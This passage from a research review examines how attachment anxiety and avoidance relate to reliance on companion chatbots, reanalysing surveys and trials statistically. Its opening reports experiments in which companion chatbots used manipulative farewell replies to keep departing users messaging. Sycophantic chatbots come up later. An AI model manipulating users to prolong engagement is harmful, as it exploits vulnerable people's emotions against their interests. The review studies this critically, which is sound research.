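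Experiments with about 3,300 American adults compared manipulative replies with an ordinary goodbye when users said they were leaving. The most effective tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after their farewell. People rarely write much after saying goodbye, so 14 times as many may still be only a few. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. Manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to give up the app.

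Counting messages is a poor way to tell which attachment patterns are vulnerable. A preoccupied user who writes "I'm sorry, I'll stay" and a dismissing user who writes "I said I'm leaving" have each sent one more message, but attachment theory suggests quite different consequences for them. Evraire and colleagues found that anxious women trusted their partners more on days after the partner had asked them for reassurance, so a companion that claims to need the user might strengthen a preoccupied person's bond with it. The same claim might drive a dismissing person away.

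The experiments can't settle this, partly because participants were leaving a companion they had just met. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may find it much harder to ignore a plea to stay. Researchers could test the idea by giving established users an attachment questionnaire, randomly varying how the companion responds to goodbyes, and recording how long users stay, what they write and whether they come back the next day.

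### How much an average can hide

None of the results above compares the effects of sycophancy across Bartholomew's four patterns, but the averages can still put limits on how badly one group might have fared.

Take the finding that warmer chatbots did not change emotional health. Suppose that preoccupied people made up 18% of the British sample, as they would under a median split if anxiety and avoidance correlated at .40, and that warmth affected nobody else. The confidence interval allows an average decline of up to 0.05 standard deviations. The decline among preoccupied people could then be as large as:

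0.05 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.28 standard deviations

The trial is therefore evidence against severe harm to preoccupied people from a month of short daily conversations, but it does not rule out a modest effect. If other participants benefited from warmth, the harm to preoccupied people could be greater. Likewise, the 6-point average increase in sadness could reflect a 6-point increase in everyone, or an increase of about 34 points in preoccupied people and none in everyone else.

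Measuring attachment would narrow these possibilities, but a trial of this size would still struggle to compare the patterns as categories. About 800 people used the warmer versions and 800 the colder ones. With the same proportions, each side would include about 144 preoccupied people and 256 secure people. Suppose that sadness ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the difference between the effect on preoccupied people and the effect on secure people would then be:

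30 × √(2/144 + 2/256) ≈ 4.4 points

Researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 12 points, which is twice the average effect of warmth. Keeping attachment anxiety as a continuous score makes the estimate much more precise because every participant contributes to it. The standard error falls to 30 × √(2/800), or 1.5 points, so researchers would have the same chance of detecting an effect that grows by about 4 points for each standard deviation of anxiety.

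A trial aimed at companion chatbots would also have to vary sycophancy and availability separately. It could give each person a sycophantic or a candid chatbot, available either at any hour or only at set times. This needn't double the sample, since each participant counts towards both comparisons. With 1,600 people, 800 would have a sycophantic chatbot and 800 a candid one, and half of each group would have unlimited access. Testing whether the two properties are worse together would take more people.

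The ethical problems would be harder to solve than the statistical ones. Researchers who recruit people because they have a preoccupied attachment pattern, and then give some of them the chatbot they expect to be harmful, take on more responsibility than those who recruit from the general public. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm during any conversation, weekly debriefings, and information about human–AI relationships at the end. A trial with unlimited access would probably also need rules for intervening when someone's use escalates, even though escalating use is one of the outcomes it would measure.

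## Surveys of attachment anxiety and avoidance among chatbot users

The trials of warm and sycophantic chatbots either did not measure attachment or reduced it to a single score. Several surveys have measured attachment anxiety separately, and a few have also measured avoidance. Participants answer questions about their relationships and their chatbot use in one sitting, so the surveys can show which users report more reliance but not why. In most of them, people with higher attachment anxiety report somewhat more reliance, but the strength of the link varies widely.

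### Bonding with the chatbot and seeing it as human

Heng and Zhang found the strongest link when they surveyed 504 Chinese users of conversational AI in spring 2024. The correlation between attachment anxiety and problematic use was .475. If scores are normally distributed, about 66% of people above the median on anxiety would also be above the median on problematic use, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

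Heng and Zhang also tested how this link might arise and who is most affected. They proposed that emotional attachment to the chatbot is a mediator, meaning that anxious people bond with the chatbot and the bond then makes it hard to stop using it. They proposed that a general tendency to see AI as human is a moderator, meaning that it strengthens or weakens the other links. They measured this tendency with items such as "I think AI is alive."

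For people with an average tendency to see AI as human, each extra point of attachment anxiety went with 0.445 points more emotional attachment to the chatbot. Each extra point of emotional attachment went with 0.384 points more problematic use. To estimate how much of the association between anxiety and problematic use runs through emotional attachment, researchers multiply these two numbers, which gives about 0.17. With emotional attachment held constant, each extra point of anxiety still went with 0.09 points more problematic use, which researchers call the direct effect.

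These numbers vary with how strongly people tend to see AI as human. The table shows values calculated from Heng and Zhang's coefficients for people one standard deviation below and above the average on this tendency. Each value is the difference in problematic use, on a five-point scale, associated with one extra point of attachment anxiety.

| Tendency to see AI as human | Through the bond | Direct | Total |
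|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Heng and Zhang conclude that attachment anxiety did not predict problematic use among people with a low tendency to see AI as human, but this is true only of the direct link. The total link in this group is about a quarter as strong as in the group with a high tendency, so anxious people who think of a chatbot as a mere program may still be at slightly greater risk. The high group is set at one standard deviation above the average, which is 3.4 out of 5 and not far above the middle of the scale.

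The mediation result is less informative than it looks because the scales for emotional attachment and problematic use may largely measure the same thing. Their correlation is .80, which rises to about .86 after correcting for measurement error in both questionnaires. Similarly, if researchers measured children's height in the morning and evening, morning height would seem to "mediate" the link between diet and evening height, but this would not show how diet affects growth.

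The role of the tendency to see AI as human is also unclear. People higher in attachment anxiety scored higher on this tendency (a correlation of .48), and holding it constant cuts the slope for anxiety from about 0.63 to 0.26. Heng and Zhang suggest that later studies treat it as a mediator, since people who badly want company may be quicker to see AI as human. If it is a mediator, 0.26 understates how much attachment anxiety matters.

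Heng and Zhang did not measure avoidance, so the result could come from preoccupied people, fearful people or both.

### Dependence among people who already use companions

The link was much weaker in a survey of people who already used AI companions. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, recruited 666 Chinese adults from online communities for these users. A third mainly wanted role play or a virtual romantic partner, and another third wanted psychological support or someone to confide in. The dependence score covered failed attempts to cut down, irritability when the companion was unavailable, and sometimes putting the companion ahead of real people. After correction for measurement error, the score's correlation with attachment anxiety was only about .21, compared with about .58 in Heng and Zhang's study (.475 before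 correction).

Attachment anxiety may affect who seeks out a companion chatbot more than how dependent they become on it. Heng and Zhang's figure could also be too high. All four of their scores correlated with one another at .47 or more, as they would if some respondents gave high answers to everything. In the newer survey, attachment anxiety correlated only .14 with how humanlike users considered their companion.

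Liu and colleagues also examined "need satisfaction", which here means feeling free, connected and capable while talking to the AI. More satisfied users were more dependent, and attachment anxiety strengthened this link. The interaction was 0.084, with every score in standard deviations:

slope of dependence on satisfaction ≈ 0.31 + 0.084 × anxiety

In Liu and colleagues' model, users who find the companion more human are more satisfied, and more satisfied users are more dependent. The slope between satisfaction and dependence is about 0.22 for users one standard deviation below average on anxiety and about 0.39 for those one standard deviation above. Multiplying each slope by 0.569, the coefficient between human-likeness and satisfaction, gives the reported indirect associations between human-likeness and dependence, which are 0.128 at low anxiety and 0.223 at high anxiety.

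This fits the idea that people find comfort harder to give up when they doubt they can get it elsewhere. But the interaction is small, adding less than 1% to the variation in dependence that the model explains, and the analysis was exploratory. One of the six dependence items is "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person", which a satisfied user would probably agree with even if they weren't dependent.

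The interaction might also have more to do with loneliness than with attachment. Loneliness correlated with attachment anxiety at about .62 and produced an almost identical interaction (0.086). Liu and colleagues replaced loneliness with attachment anxiety instead of testing both together. The loneliness interaction shrank to 0.057 and was no longer statistically significant among the 583 people who mainly used one of five named companion apps, but it was 0.373 among the 83 who used other products. Liu and colleagues don't report the attachment interaction separately for these two groups, so it could depend heavily on the same 83 people.

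In *Will users fall in love with ChatGPT?*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2025) surveyed 466 people who had had emotional interactions with ChatGPT. They used a theory that divides love into intimacy, passion and commitment, and linked these feelings to emotional dependence. In line with the findings above, they conclude that anxiously attached users are "predisposed" to become dependent. According to Dagnino and colleagues, anxious attachment is a moderator in this model. If so, the finding may mean that loving feelings are more strongly associated with dependence in anxious users than in others, which could be true even if anxious users were no more dependent on average. "Predisposed" also implies that the anxiety came first, which a single survey can't establish.

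*Attachment, Anthropomorphism and Usage Frequency in the context of Relational Dependence*, a student thesis from Dublin Business School, tested the simpler question of whether people with more attachment anxiety are more dependent on chatbots. Among 149 frequent users of general-purpose chatbots, more anxiously attached users were more dependent (standardized coefficient .24). Seeing the chatbot as human was a somewhat stronger predictor (.33). The sample is small, but the result is closer to that of Liu and colleagues than to Heng and Zhang's.

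### Easier than people, but no more comforting

In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, Greenwood and Shang (2026) surveyed 361 American chatbot users, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. Attachment anxiety was unrelated to how often people used chatbots or how comforting they found them, although Greenwood and Shang had expected anxious people to find them more comforting. They measured comfort with items such as "chatbots are a great source of emotional support for me".

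Participants with more attachment anxiety tended to find chatbots easier to deal with than people. The correlation was .15 with age group held constant. In the younger group, each extra point of attachment anxiety on a five-point scale was associated with a rating of ease 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the older group, the increase was about 0.21 points, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

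A survey of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .15. It could easily miss a weaker one, but it would be very unlikely to miss one as strong as the .50 that Heng and Zhang found between attachment anxiety and emotional attachment to the chatbot. Age doesn't explain the disagreement. The younger group was both more anxious and more comforted by chatbots, but the age gap in comfort was so small that it would produce a correlation of only about .04 between anxiety and comfort.

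Differences in what people use chatbots for are a more plausible explanation. Greenwood and Shang included anyone who had ever used a chatbot, many of whom may never have discussed their feelings with one. The surveys by Liu and colleagues and by Chen, Jing and colleagues covered people who used AI companions or had emotional conversations with ChatGPT. Attachment anxiety might matter only once someone discusses their worries with a chatbot. However, Heng and Zhang did not select participants for emotional use either, so this explanation is incomplete.

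Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers group their questions. Wang and colleagues found that attachment anxiety predicted emotional engagement with ChatGPT among young adults, which seems to contradict Greenwood and Shang. But one of Wang and colleagues' three engagement items is about finding it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people. Greenwood and Shang would have counted that item as ease, which they also found was linked to attachment anxiety.

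People may find a chatbot easier than other people because they find other people difficult. Someone who dreads asking a friend for help will agree that a chatbot is easier, even if its answers don't comfort them. This preference could be the start of harmful reliance if they stop asking friends altogether, but it could also stay harmless. Greenwood and Shang did not measure dependence or loss of control, so their results don't refute a link between attachment anxiety and either of these. The results do count against the idea that anxiously attached people in general use chatbots more or take more comfort in them.

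An older survey also found that attachment style had no significant effect on how much people used ChatGPT or why. *Users' Attachment Styles and ChatGPT Interaction* (Hsieh and Oh, 2024) sorted 322 ChatGPT users into secure, avoidant and anxious groups.

### When both scores enter the model

Measuring avoidance as well as anxiety can make a large difference, as a survey about AI counselling shows. For *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling*, Wu, Liew and Dorahy (2025) recruited 239 American adults who had never used AI for mental health support. Participants read an article about AI counselling and rated how likely they were to try it. Because earlier work had linked attachment anxiety to lower trust in AI, Wu and colleagues expected anxiously attached people to be less willing to try it.

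People with higher attachment anxiety were slightly more willing to use AI counselling. Each extra point of anxiety was associated with 1.39 times the odds of giving a higher rating (p = .04), after adjusting for avoidance, age and gender. Higher avoidance was associated with lower ratings, but not significantly (p = .09). Among the 116 people who knew nothing about AI counselling, the odds ratio for anxiety was 1.74.

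On its own, however, attachment anxiety hardly correlated with willingness (.06). Wu and colleagues suggest that age was hiding the effect, since older people were less anxious. Their correlations indicate that avoidance hid more of it. Holding age constant raises the coefficient for anxiety from .06 to only about .08, while holding avoidance constant raises it to about .16. Anxiety and avoidance correlated .67, so most anxious people were also avoidant, and the opposite associations of the two with willingness roughly cancelled out.

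In Bartholomew's terms, a positive coefficient for anxiety and a negative one for avoidance would mean that preoccupied people are the most willing and dismissing people the least. But because anxiety and avoidance correlate at .67, a median split would put only about 13% of the sample in each of those groups. The other 73% or so would be secure or fearful, and the regression model predicts almost the same willingness for both. A survey that measured only anxiety would therefore find almost no association with willingness in this sample, even if preoccupied people were more willing than others.

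The result is only suggestive, because it comes from a single question about something participants had never tried, and a p-value of .04 is weak evidence for an effect opposite to the one predicted. Trust in AI counselling correlated far more strongly with willingness (.77), and neither attachment score was significantly related to trust.

Findings on avoidance are less consistent than those on anxiety. *The Influence of Attachment Style Variations on Problematic Use of AI Chatbots*, based on 534 questionnaires, links avoidance to problematic use mainly through social anxiety. It links anxious attachment to problematic use through both social anxiety and empathy, because anxious people, unlike avoidant people, felt more empathy in their exchanges with the chatbot. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that more avoidant people trusted ChatGPT less, which should make them rely on it less.

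These two results may describe different people, with the link through social anxiety coming mainly from fearful people and the lower trust mainly from dismissing people. If so, the average effect of avoidance in a survey would depend on how many of each it recruited. These surveys don't test the combination of anxiety and avoidance, so they can't show whether this is the case.

### Which came first, and what else might explain both

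Even a strong and consistent correlation would leave open whether insecurity leads to reliance. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications on attachment to chatbots, dependence on them and related topics. Only 22 reported first-hand findings about users, as opposed to concepts or new questionnaires. Yan rated 16 of these as weak evidence of cause and effect, six as moderate and none as strong. One person chose and rated all the studies, and Yan kept no full record of the searches, so another reviewer might select or rate them differently. But the evidence about cause and effect would still be limited, because most of the studies questioned people only once.

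Yan applies this criticism to Heng and Zhang's survey. Attachment insecurity may come before chatbot use, develop alongside it, or reflect something else that nobody measured. The mediation analysis can't distinguish between these possibilities. The correlation between attachment anxiety and problematic use falls from .475 to about .14 when emotional attachment to the chatbot is held constant, but it would fall by the same amount if the causation ran in reverse, with problematic use leading to emotional attachment and that attachment making people more anxious about their human relationships.

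Chatbot use might also increase attachment anxiety. Someone who has spent months with an endlessly patient chatbot might start to find a partner's ordinary silences more alarming, and would then score higher on attachment anxiety. This is less plausible as a full explanation, however, since people usually have years of experience with partners and friends before they first use a chatbot.

Loneliness is an obvious candidate for a common cause. The estimates from Liu and colleagues allow a rough check. Loneliness correlated .62 with attachment anxiety and .21 with dependence. If loneliness were the only reason for the link between anxiety and dependence, the two should correlate at:

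0.62 × 0.21 ≈ 0.13

The actual correlation between attachment anxiety and dependence was about .21, so loneliness could account for over half of it. Holding loneliness constant would reduce it to about .10, which is also roughly what would remain between loneliness and dependence if attachment anxiety were held constant. The two predictors are so closely related that these data can't show which one matters.

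Adjusting for loneliness could also remove part of the effect that researchers are looking for. For example, a preoccupied man might wear out his friends with constant requests for reassurance, end up lonely, and turn to a chatbot. His attachment anxiety would have contributed to his reliance by making him lonely, so a model that holds loneliness constant would leave that contribution out.

Social anxiety raises the same difficulty. PsyPost's *People with insecure affective attachment are more likely to be socially anxious* reports a meta-analysis of 42 papers covering 21,332 people. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, a survey of 395 Chinese adults that didn't measure attachment, found that socially anxious people relied on chatbots more, although the link was weaker among those who felt well supported by family and friends. Support from family and friends might also lower the risk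 for preoccupied people, but a study would have to measure both attachment and support to test this.

The evidence on depression is thinner. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* compared about 200 students by whether they screened positive for anxiety or depression. Those who screened positive for anxiety scored 3.1 points higher on chatbot dependence, and those who screened positive for depression scored 2.7 points higher. Only the difference for anxiety was statistically significant, but the two are too similar in size to conclude that dependence is linked to anxiety and not to depression.

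Neuroticism, a general tendency towards negative emotion, could explain several of these links. Someone high in neuroticism might worry about being abandoned, feel lonely and find it hard to stop using a chatbot, without any of these causing the others. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and identified neuroticism, social network size and problematic use as factors in loneliness. The amount of chatbot use did not directly predict loneliness.

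### Following users over time

Researchers can test whether attachment insecurity or chatbot use comes first by surveying the same people repeatedly and checking whether one predicts later changes in the other. The longer studies have mostly tracked loneliness instead of attachment. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company. Increased use also predicted greater loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not significantly predict scores on the broader measure of social connection.

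According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. Other evidence also suggests that loneliness and chatbot use influence each other. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis by Dong and colleagues, covering 21 papers, that found positive effects of chatbot use on loneliness and of loneliness on chatbot use.

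These results make it more plausible that insecure people turn to chatbots, since people high in attachment anxiety also tend to be lonelier. They don't show that attachment anxiety itself predicts who will become dependent, because loneliness could be the cause. To separate the two explanations, a study has to measure both attachment and loneliness, so that it can distinguish people such as a preoccupied woman with many friends from a secure man who has just moved abroad.

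*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports a survey of students at three points in time. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were later more anxious about social interaction, and this anxiety predicted later loneliness. Over one of the two intervals, though, feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted less loneliness. The researchers tried a stricter model that separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student, but it didn't produce a stable solution. Even with repeated questionnaires, the results could therefore reflect lasting traits, and attachment anxiety is one of the likelier candidates. A student who has always feared rejection may rely on a chatbot and feel nervous in company all year, without either causing the other.

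## Surveys that compare all four patterns

Most surveys of chatbot users measure attachment anxiety alone, or estimate one effect for anxiety and another for avoidance. Only a few report separate results for fearful people. One of these, a survey of companion app users, suggests that loneliness is correlated with closeness to a chatbot among dismissing and fearful users but hardly at all among preoccupied ones. This is surprising because surveys of attachment anxiety had suggested that preoccupied users were the main group to worry about.

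### Loneliness and intimacy among companion users

Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 users of AI companions. They recruited mainly from online communities for Replika, with the support of the company behind the app, and also from communities for Character AI and other products. More than half of the participants talked to their companion several times a day, and a quarter had used it for over two years. About a third described it as a friend and a quarter as a romantic partner, and individual descriptions included "angel of mercy" and "a toy".

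Participants rated their intimacy with the companion on five statements, such as "My AI companion cares deeply for me". They also answered six questions about loneliness and a 12-item form of the Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire. Both intimacy and loneliness were scored from one to seven. Ciriello and colleagues sorted participants into the four patterns, calling the dismissing group "avoidant", the preoccupied group "anxious" and the fearful group "ambivalent". They then estimated how intimacy varied with loneliness within each group.

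| Pattern | Approximate number of users | Slope of intimacy on loneliness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 153 | −0.174 | −0.365 to 0.015 |
| Dismissing | 28 | 0.374 | 0.058 to 0.689 |
| Preoccupied | 50 | 0.097 | −0.071 to 0.265 |
| Fearful | 46 | 0.262 | 0.055 to 0.468 |

A slope is the difference in intimacy that goes with one extra point of loneliness. Of two otherwise similar dismissing users, one who is a point lonelier tends to report 0.374 points more intimacy. The most and least lonely dismissing users are six points apart, so the difference between them would be about 2.2 points. For preoccupied users, the same gap in loneliness would go with a difference of about 0.6 points, and the data are compatible with no difference.

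Ciriello and colleagues suggest that dismissing and fearful people can let themselves get close to a companion chatbot because they control it and it cannot hurt them as a person can. They cite earlier research in which avoidant people felt more intimacy when nothing was at stake with the other person. They also suggest that secure people who feel lonely look for human company and use the chatbot as a supplement.

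### A steep slope can go with low intimacy

The slopes compare lonelier and less lonely people within each group, so they do not show which group feels closest to its chatbots. For example, if dismissing users with a loneliness score of 2 averaged 3.5 for intimacy and preoccupied users with the same score averaged 5.5, the slopes in the table would give averages of about 5.0 and 5.9 at a loneliness score of 6. Preoccupied users would feel closer to their companions at every loneliness score from 2 to 6, even though their slope is much flatter.

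Ciriello and colleagues do not report average intimacy for each pattern, so this invented case could be true. A flat slope might even be a sign of strong attachment to the chatbot. Preoccupied people want closeness whether or not they are lonely at the moment, and someone who already strongly agrees with all five statements cannot score higher when they feel lonelier.

The order of events is also uncertain. Ciriello and colleagues treat loneliness as the starting point, but they acknowledge that intimacy with a companion chatbot could come first. If dismissing and fearful users who grow close to a chatbot see less of other people and therefore become lonelier, the same slopes would be more worrying than they are under the paper's interpretation.

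Older users also reported more intimacy, by 0.022 points per year of age. A user of 60 would therefore report about 0.44 points more than an otherwise similar user of 40, slightly more than the difference associated with a full point of loneliness among dismissing users.

### Are dismissing and fearful users the most exposed?

The dismissing slope differs significantly from zero and the preoccupied slope does not, but this doesn't show that the two slopes differ from each other. Their overlapping confidence intervals don't rule out a difference either. Estimated from the published intervals, the dismissing slope exceeds the preoccupied slope by 0.28, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.63, and the fearful slope exceeds it by 0.17, with an interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.43. Both intervals include zero, so the survey doesn't show that dismissing or fearful users respond to loneliness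 more strongly than preoccupied users do.

The evidence for a contrast with secure users is stronger. The dismissing slope is about 0.55 higher than the secure one (p = .004), and the fearful slope is about 0.44 higher (p = .002). The preoccupied slope is also higher, by 0.27 (p = .035), but that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The secure slope could be zero, so the data only weakly support the idea that secure people withdraw from a companion when they are lonely.

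How Ciriello and colleagues formed the groups adds to the uncertainty. They describe a median split, but 73% of participants ended up on the low side for avoidance and 55% counted as secure, which a split at the sample's own median would not normally produce. Perhaps they split at the midpoint of the answer scale instead, which would mean that their dismissing users did lean towards disliking closeness. Either way, in a group of only 28, moving a few people across the cutoff could change the slope considerably.

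The steep slope depends on lonely dismissing people, who are a slightly unusual group. Bartholomew described dismissing people as denying that they want more contact, so those who readily say that they lack companionship may be close to the boundary with the fearful pattern.

Dismissing people made up only 10% of the sample, whereas population studies that Ciriello and colleagues cite classify 23–25% of people as "avoidant". Those studies used other measures, so the comparison is rough. One plausible explanation is that most dismissing people have no interest in joining a Replika community, and the few who do join want closeness on their own terms. If so, each of the rival predictions about dismissing people could be right for some of them.

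The largest gap is that the five statements measure intimacy but not harm, such as whether users feel distressed without the companion, have trouble stopping or have lost anything by using it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people's bonds with robots and chatbots can be meaningful but that the evidence does not show true attachment or a behavioural addiction. Ciriello and colleagues recommend that companies protect avoidant and ambivalent users against "escalating dependency", for instance by making long sessions harder to continue. That might be a good idea, but their survey did not measure dependency.

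### Who would choose an AI therapist?

In *Predicting Engagement With Conversational Agents in Mental Health Therapy*, Guglielmucci and Di Basilio (2025) used Bartholomew and Horowitz's model more directly. They gave the Relationship Questionnaire to 735 psychology students in Rome, about three quarters of them women. The students rated all four of its paragraphs, so the researchers did not have to sort anyone into a group. The students also rated, from one to five, their willingness to have psychotherapy conducted entirely by AI.

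In Guglielmucci and Di Basilio's survey, ratings of the four attachment paragraphs hardly predicted willingness to use AI therapy. In the final model, each extra point on the fearful paragraph went with 0.94 times the odds of a more willing answer, compared with 0.95 for the preoccupied paragraph, 0.96 for the dismissing one and 1.04 for the secure one. Guglielmucci and Di Basilio thought that both fearful and dismissing people might feel safer with an AI than with a human therapist, but higher ratings on all three insecure patterns went with very slightly lower willingness.

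The paper gives conflicting evidence on whether these small associations are real. An earlier version of the model gave similar odds ratios, but none were statistically significant. The table for the final model marks the three insecure patterns as highly significant, but it also marks age that way, with an odds ratio of 1.000, so the markings are probably a mistake. The reported reliability of .97 for the Relationship Questionnaire is also strange, because it implies that students who agreed with the secure paragraph tended to agree with the fearful one too, which describes the opposite experience.

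Guglielmucci and Di Basilio nevertheless conclude in their discussion that people with avoidant attachment styles are more inclined towards AI therapy. They reason that such people are less willing to see a human therapist, but the survey did not ask about willingness to see one.

Their idea has some indirect support, because students who were more afraid of sharing personal matters with professionals were more willing to try AI therapy. That fear is a large part of why a fearful person would prefer a chatbot, but the researchers held it constant when they estimated the effect of the fearful paragraph. This may have removed most of the effect they were looking for. A simple comparison without the adjustment would be more informative about actual fearful people.

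Even a clear preference for AI therapy would not amount to reliance. A fearful student might choose it for its privacy, complete eight sessions and then stop, while a preoccupied student might insist on a human therapist and still message ChatGPT twenty times between appointments. Guglielmucci and Di Basilio deliberately left out students' own use of AI for psychological support. Their trust questionnaire did include the item "When I have a personal problem, I usually ask AI for advice", which is closer to reliance than the therapy question. But they used the trust score to predict willingness and did not analyse it as an outcome.

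### Dependence on language models

*Attached to the Algorithm* (Zapf, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 515 university staff and students who had used a language model. It assessed their attachment with the full revised attachment questionnaire and measured their dependence on the model with a 12-item scale. The scale separates relational dependency (treating the model as a companion) from instrumental dependency (relying on it for tasks and decisions).

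Fearful people scored highest on relational dependency and secure people lowest. The two patterns high in avoidance scored highest on instrumental dependency, with fearful people slightly above dismissing people. The dismissing group's high score fits their preference for handling things alone, since they can ask a chatbot to check a decision without involving another person.

Instrumental dependency could be harmful if it replaced conversations in which colleagues might have helped, but a high score doesn't show that this has happened. The same is true of relational dependency. Liebherr and Ali (2025), who developed the scale with colleagues, deliberately moved away from questionnaires based on addiction symptoms and do not assume that dependency is dysfunctional.

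Fearful people also had the highest scores for problematic social media use in *Attachment, grandiose and vulnerable narcissism, interpersonal competence, and problematic social media use* (Harbaugh, 2026), a study of 555 people who completed questionnaires. Secure people had the lowest scores, followed by dismissing and then preoccupied people, and all four groups differed significantly.

The study grouped people with similar answers using a statistical procedure called latent profile analysis, rather than a median split. The evidence for exactly four groups was weak. The test that favoured four over three gave p = .0495, and BIC, a common criterion that penalizes complicated models, favoured two. Harbaugh chose four partly because they matched attachment theory. Fearful people may also have trouble with social media for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot, since other users can ignore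 or criticize them.

The evidence for harmful reliance is stronger for fearful users than for dismissing ones. Fearful people have the highest relational dependency in the survey by Zapf and colleagues, and in the companion survey their intimacy rises more with loneliness than secure people's does. The case for dismissing users depends mainly on a slope estimated from 28 people. It also conflicts with the survey of AI counselling by Wu and colleagues, in which more avoidant people were, if anything, less willing to try it. But no survey here shows that fearful users come to more harm than preoccupied ones.

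### Testing the fearful pattern without categories

Studies that don't separate fearful people from other groups can easily overlook them. Hsieh and Oh had no fearful group, so any fearful users must have been counted in other groups. Studies that score anxiety and avoidance count fearful people as high on both. If a study splits users at the median anxiety score, and the two scores correlate as Fraley found, almost two thirds of the "anxious" half are fearful. A finding about anxious users is then mostly about people who are also uncomfortable with closeness.

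Fearful and preoccupied people might turn to chatbots for different reasons. Greenwood and Shang suggest that chatbots may appeal to people whose anxieties stop them from asking others for support, or to people who need more reassurance than others can give. The first description fits fearful people and the second preoccupied people. A survey that measures only anxiety can't show whether users need help to approach a friend at all or to stop asking the same friend for reassurance again.

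The product term, b₃ × (anxiety × avoidance), lets researchers test whether fearful users are a special case without sorting anyone into a group. It makes the effect of anxiety on reliance depend on how avoidant a person is:

effect of one extra unit of anxiety = b₁ + b₃ × avoidance

Here avoidance is measured from the sample average. If b₃ is zero, a fearful person's reliance is the sum of the separate effects of anxiety and avoidance. Fearful users rely on the chatbot more than that sum predicts if b₃ is positive, and less if it is negative.

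Fearful people have the highest relational dependency, but they would also if anxiety and avoidance each raised dependency separately. The finding therefore doesn't show that the combination has an effect of its own.

The four slopes from the companion survey allow a rough version of the test. Compared with the secure slope, being preoccupied adds 0.271 and being dismissing adds 0.548. If the two effects simply added up, the fearful slope would be:

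−0.174 + 0.271 + 0.548 = 0.645

The actual slope was 0.262, or 0.383 lower. The confidence interval for this gap is roughly −0.84 to 0.07, so the gap could be due to chance. Still, it doesn't support the idea that wanting closeness and fearing it combine to make a lonely person especially likely to bond with a chatbot. Either kind of insecurity may be enough. To repeat the test without categories, Ciriello and colleagues would need to include the product of loneliness and both attachment scores, along with the product of each pair.

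Such tests need large samples. If all scores are in standard deviations, anxiety and avoidance correlate at .40, and b₃ is 0.10, then a fearful person one standard deviation above average on both scores would be 0.10 standard deviations more reliant than the separate effects predict. Researchers would need about 680 people for an 80% chance of detecting this. Short attachment questionnaires make the effect harder to detect, because errors in both scores carry over into their product. If each score has a reliability of about .70, nearly half of the variation in the product is noise.

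A significant product term can also be misleading. Reliance might rise steeply only among the most anxious people, whatever their avoidance. Because very anxious people also tend to be avoidant, the product term would partly reflect that steep rise, and fearful people would seem more reliant than their anxiety and avoidance separately predict. Researchers can guard against this by adding the squares of the anxiety and avoidance scores to the model.

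A different problem is that scales on which most people score near the bottom can make anxiety and avoidance appear to interact when their effects simply add up. Suppose each adds one unit of dependence, but the items are so extreme that no one with only one unit agrees with any of them. Preoccupied and dismissing users would then get the same minimum score as secure users, and only fearful users, with two units, would score higher. This is a real risk because most people disagree with nearly every item on existing scales of emotional dependence. Researchers would need to include some milder items to avoid it.

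## Chat logs, interviews and accounts from users

People may not notice how they use a chatbot, or may not want to admit it on a questionnaire. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of users treated a chatbot as a companion in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used it for companionship. The size of that gap depends on how broadly researchers define companionship. Still, the gap is a good reason to look at what people type, although chat logs seldom come with an attachment score.

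### What anxious and avoidant users typed

Wang and colleagues surveyed 168 young ChatGPT users, 105 of whom supplied a usable export of their conversations. The exports went back between three months and three years.

In the survey, people with higher attachment anxiety reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT (β = 0.43). Emotional engagement meant feeling understood by ChatGPT, feeling relieved after discussing personal matters with it, and finding it easier to confide in than people. Avoidance was unrelated to this score. Anxious people also trusted ChatGPT more (β = 0.27), and avoidant people trusted it less (β = −0.15). Before ChatGPT existed, Gillath and colleagues had found that anxious people trusted AI less. But the newer survey's only trust item was about getting accurate information, so it doesn't show whether anxious users trust ChatGPT with their feelings.

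The paper calls these coefficients standardized, but their standard errors vary too much between outcomes for that to be right. Judging by the test statistics, attachment anxiety was linked about equally strongly to engagement (4.70) and trust (4.34).

In the chat logs, people with more attachment anxiety used more emotional words (a correlation of .31) and more words such as "I" and "me" (.28). The emotional words included positive ones, such as "love" and "happy", as well as negative ones, such as "bad" and "hurt". Attachment avoidance had no reliable link with any of the language measures.

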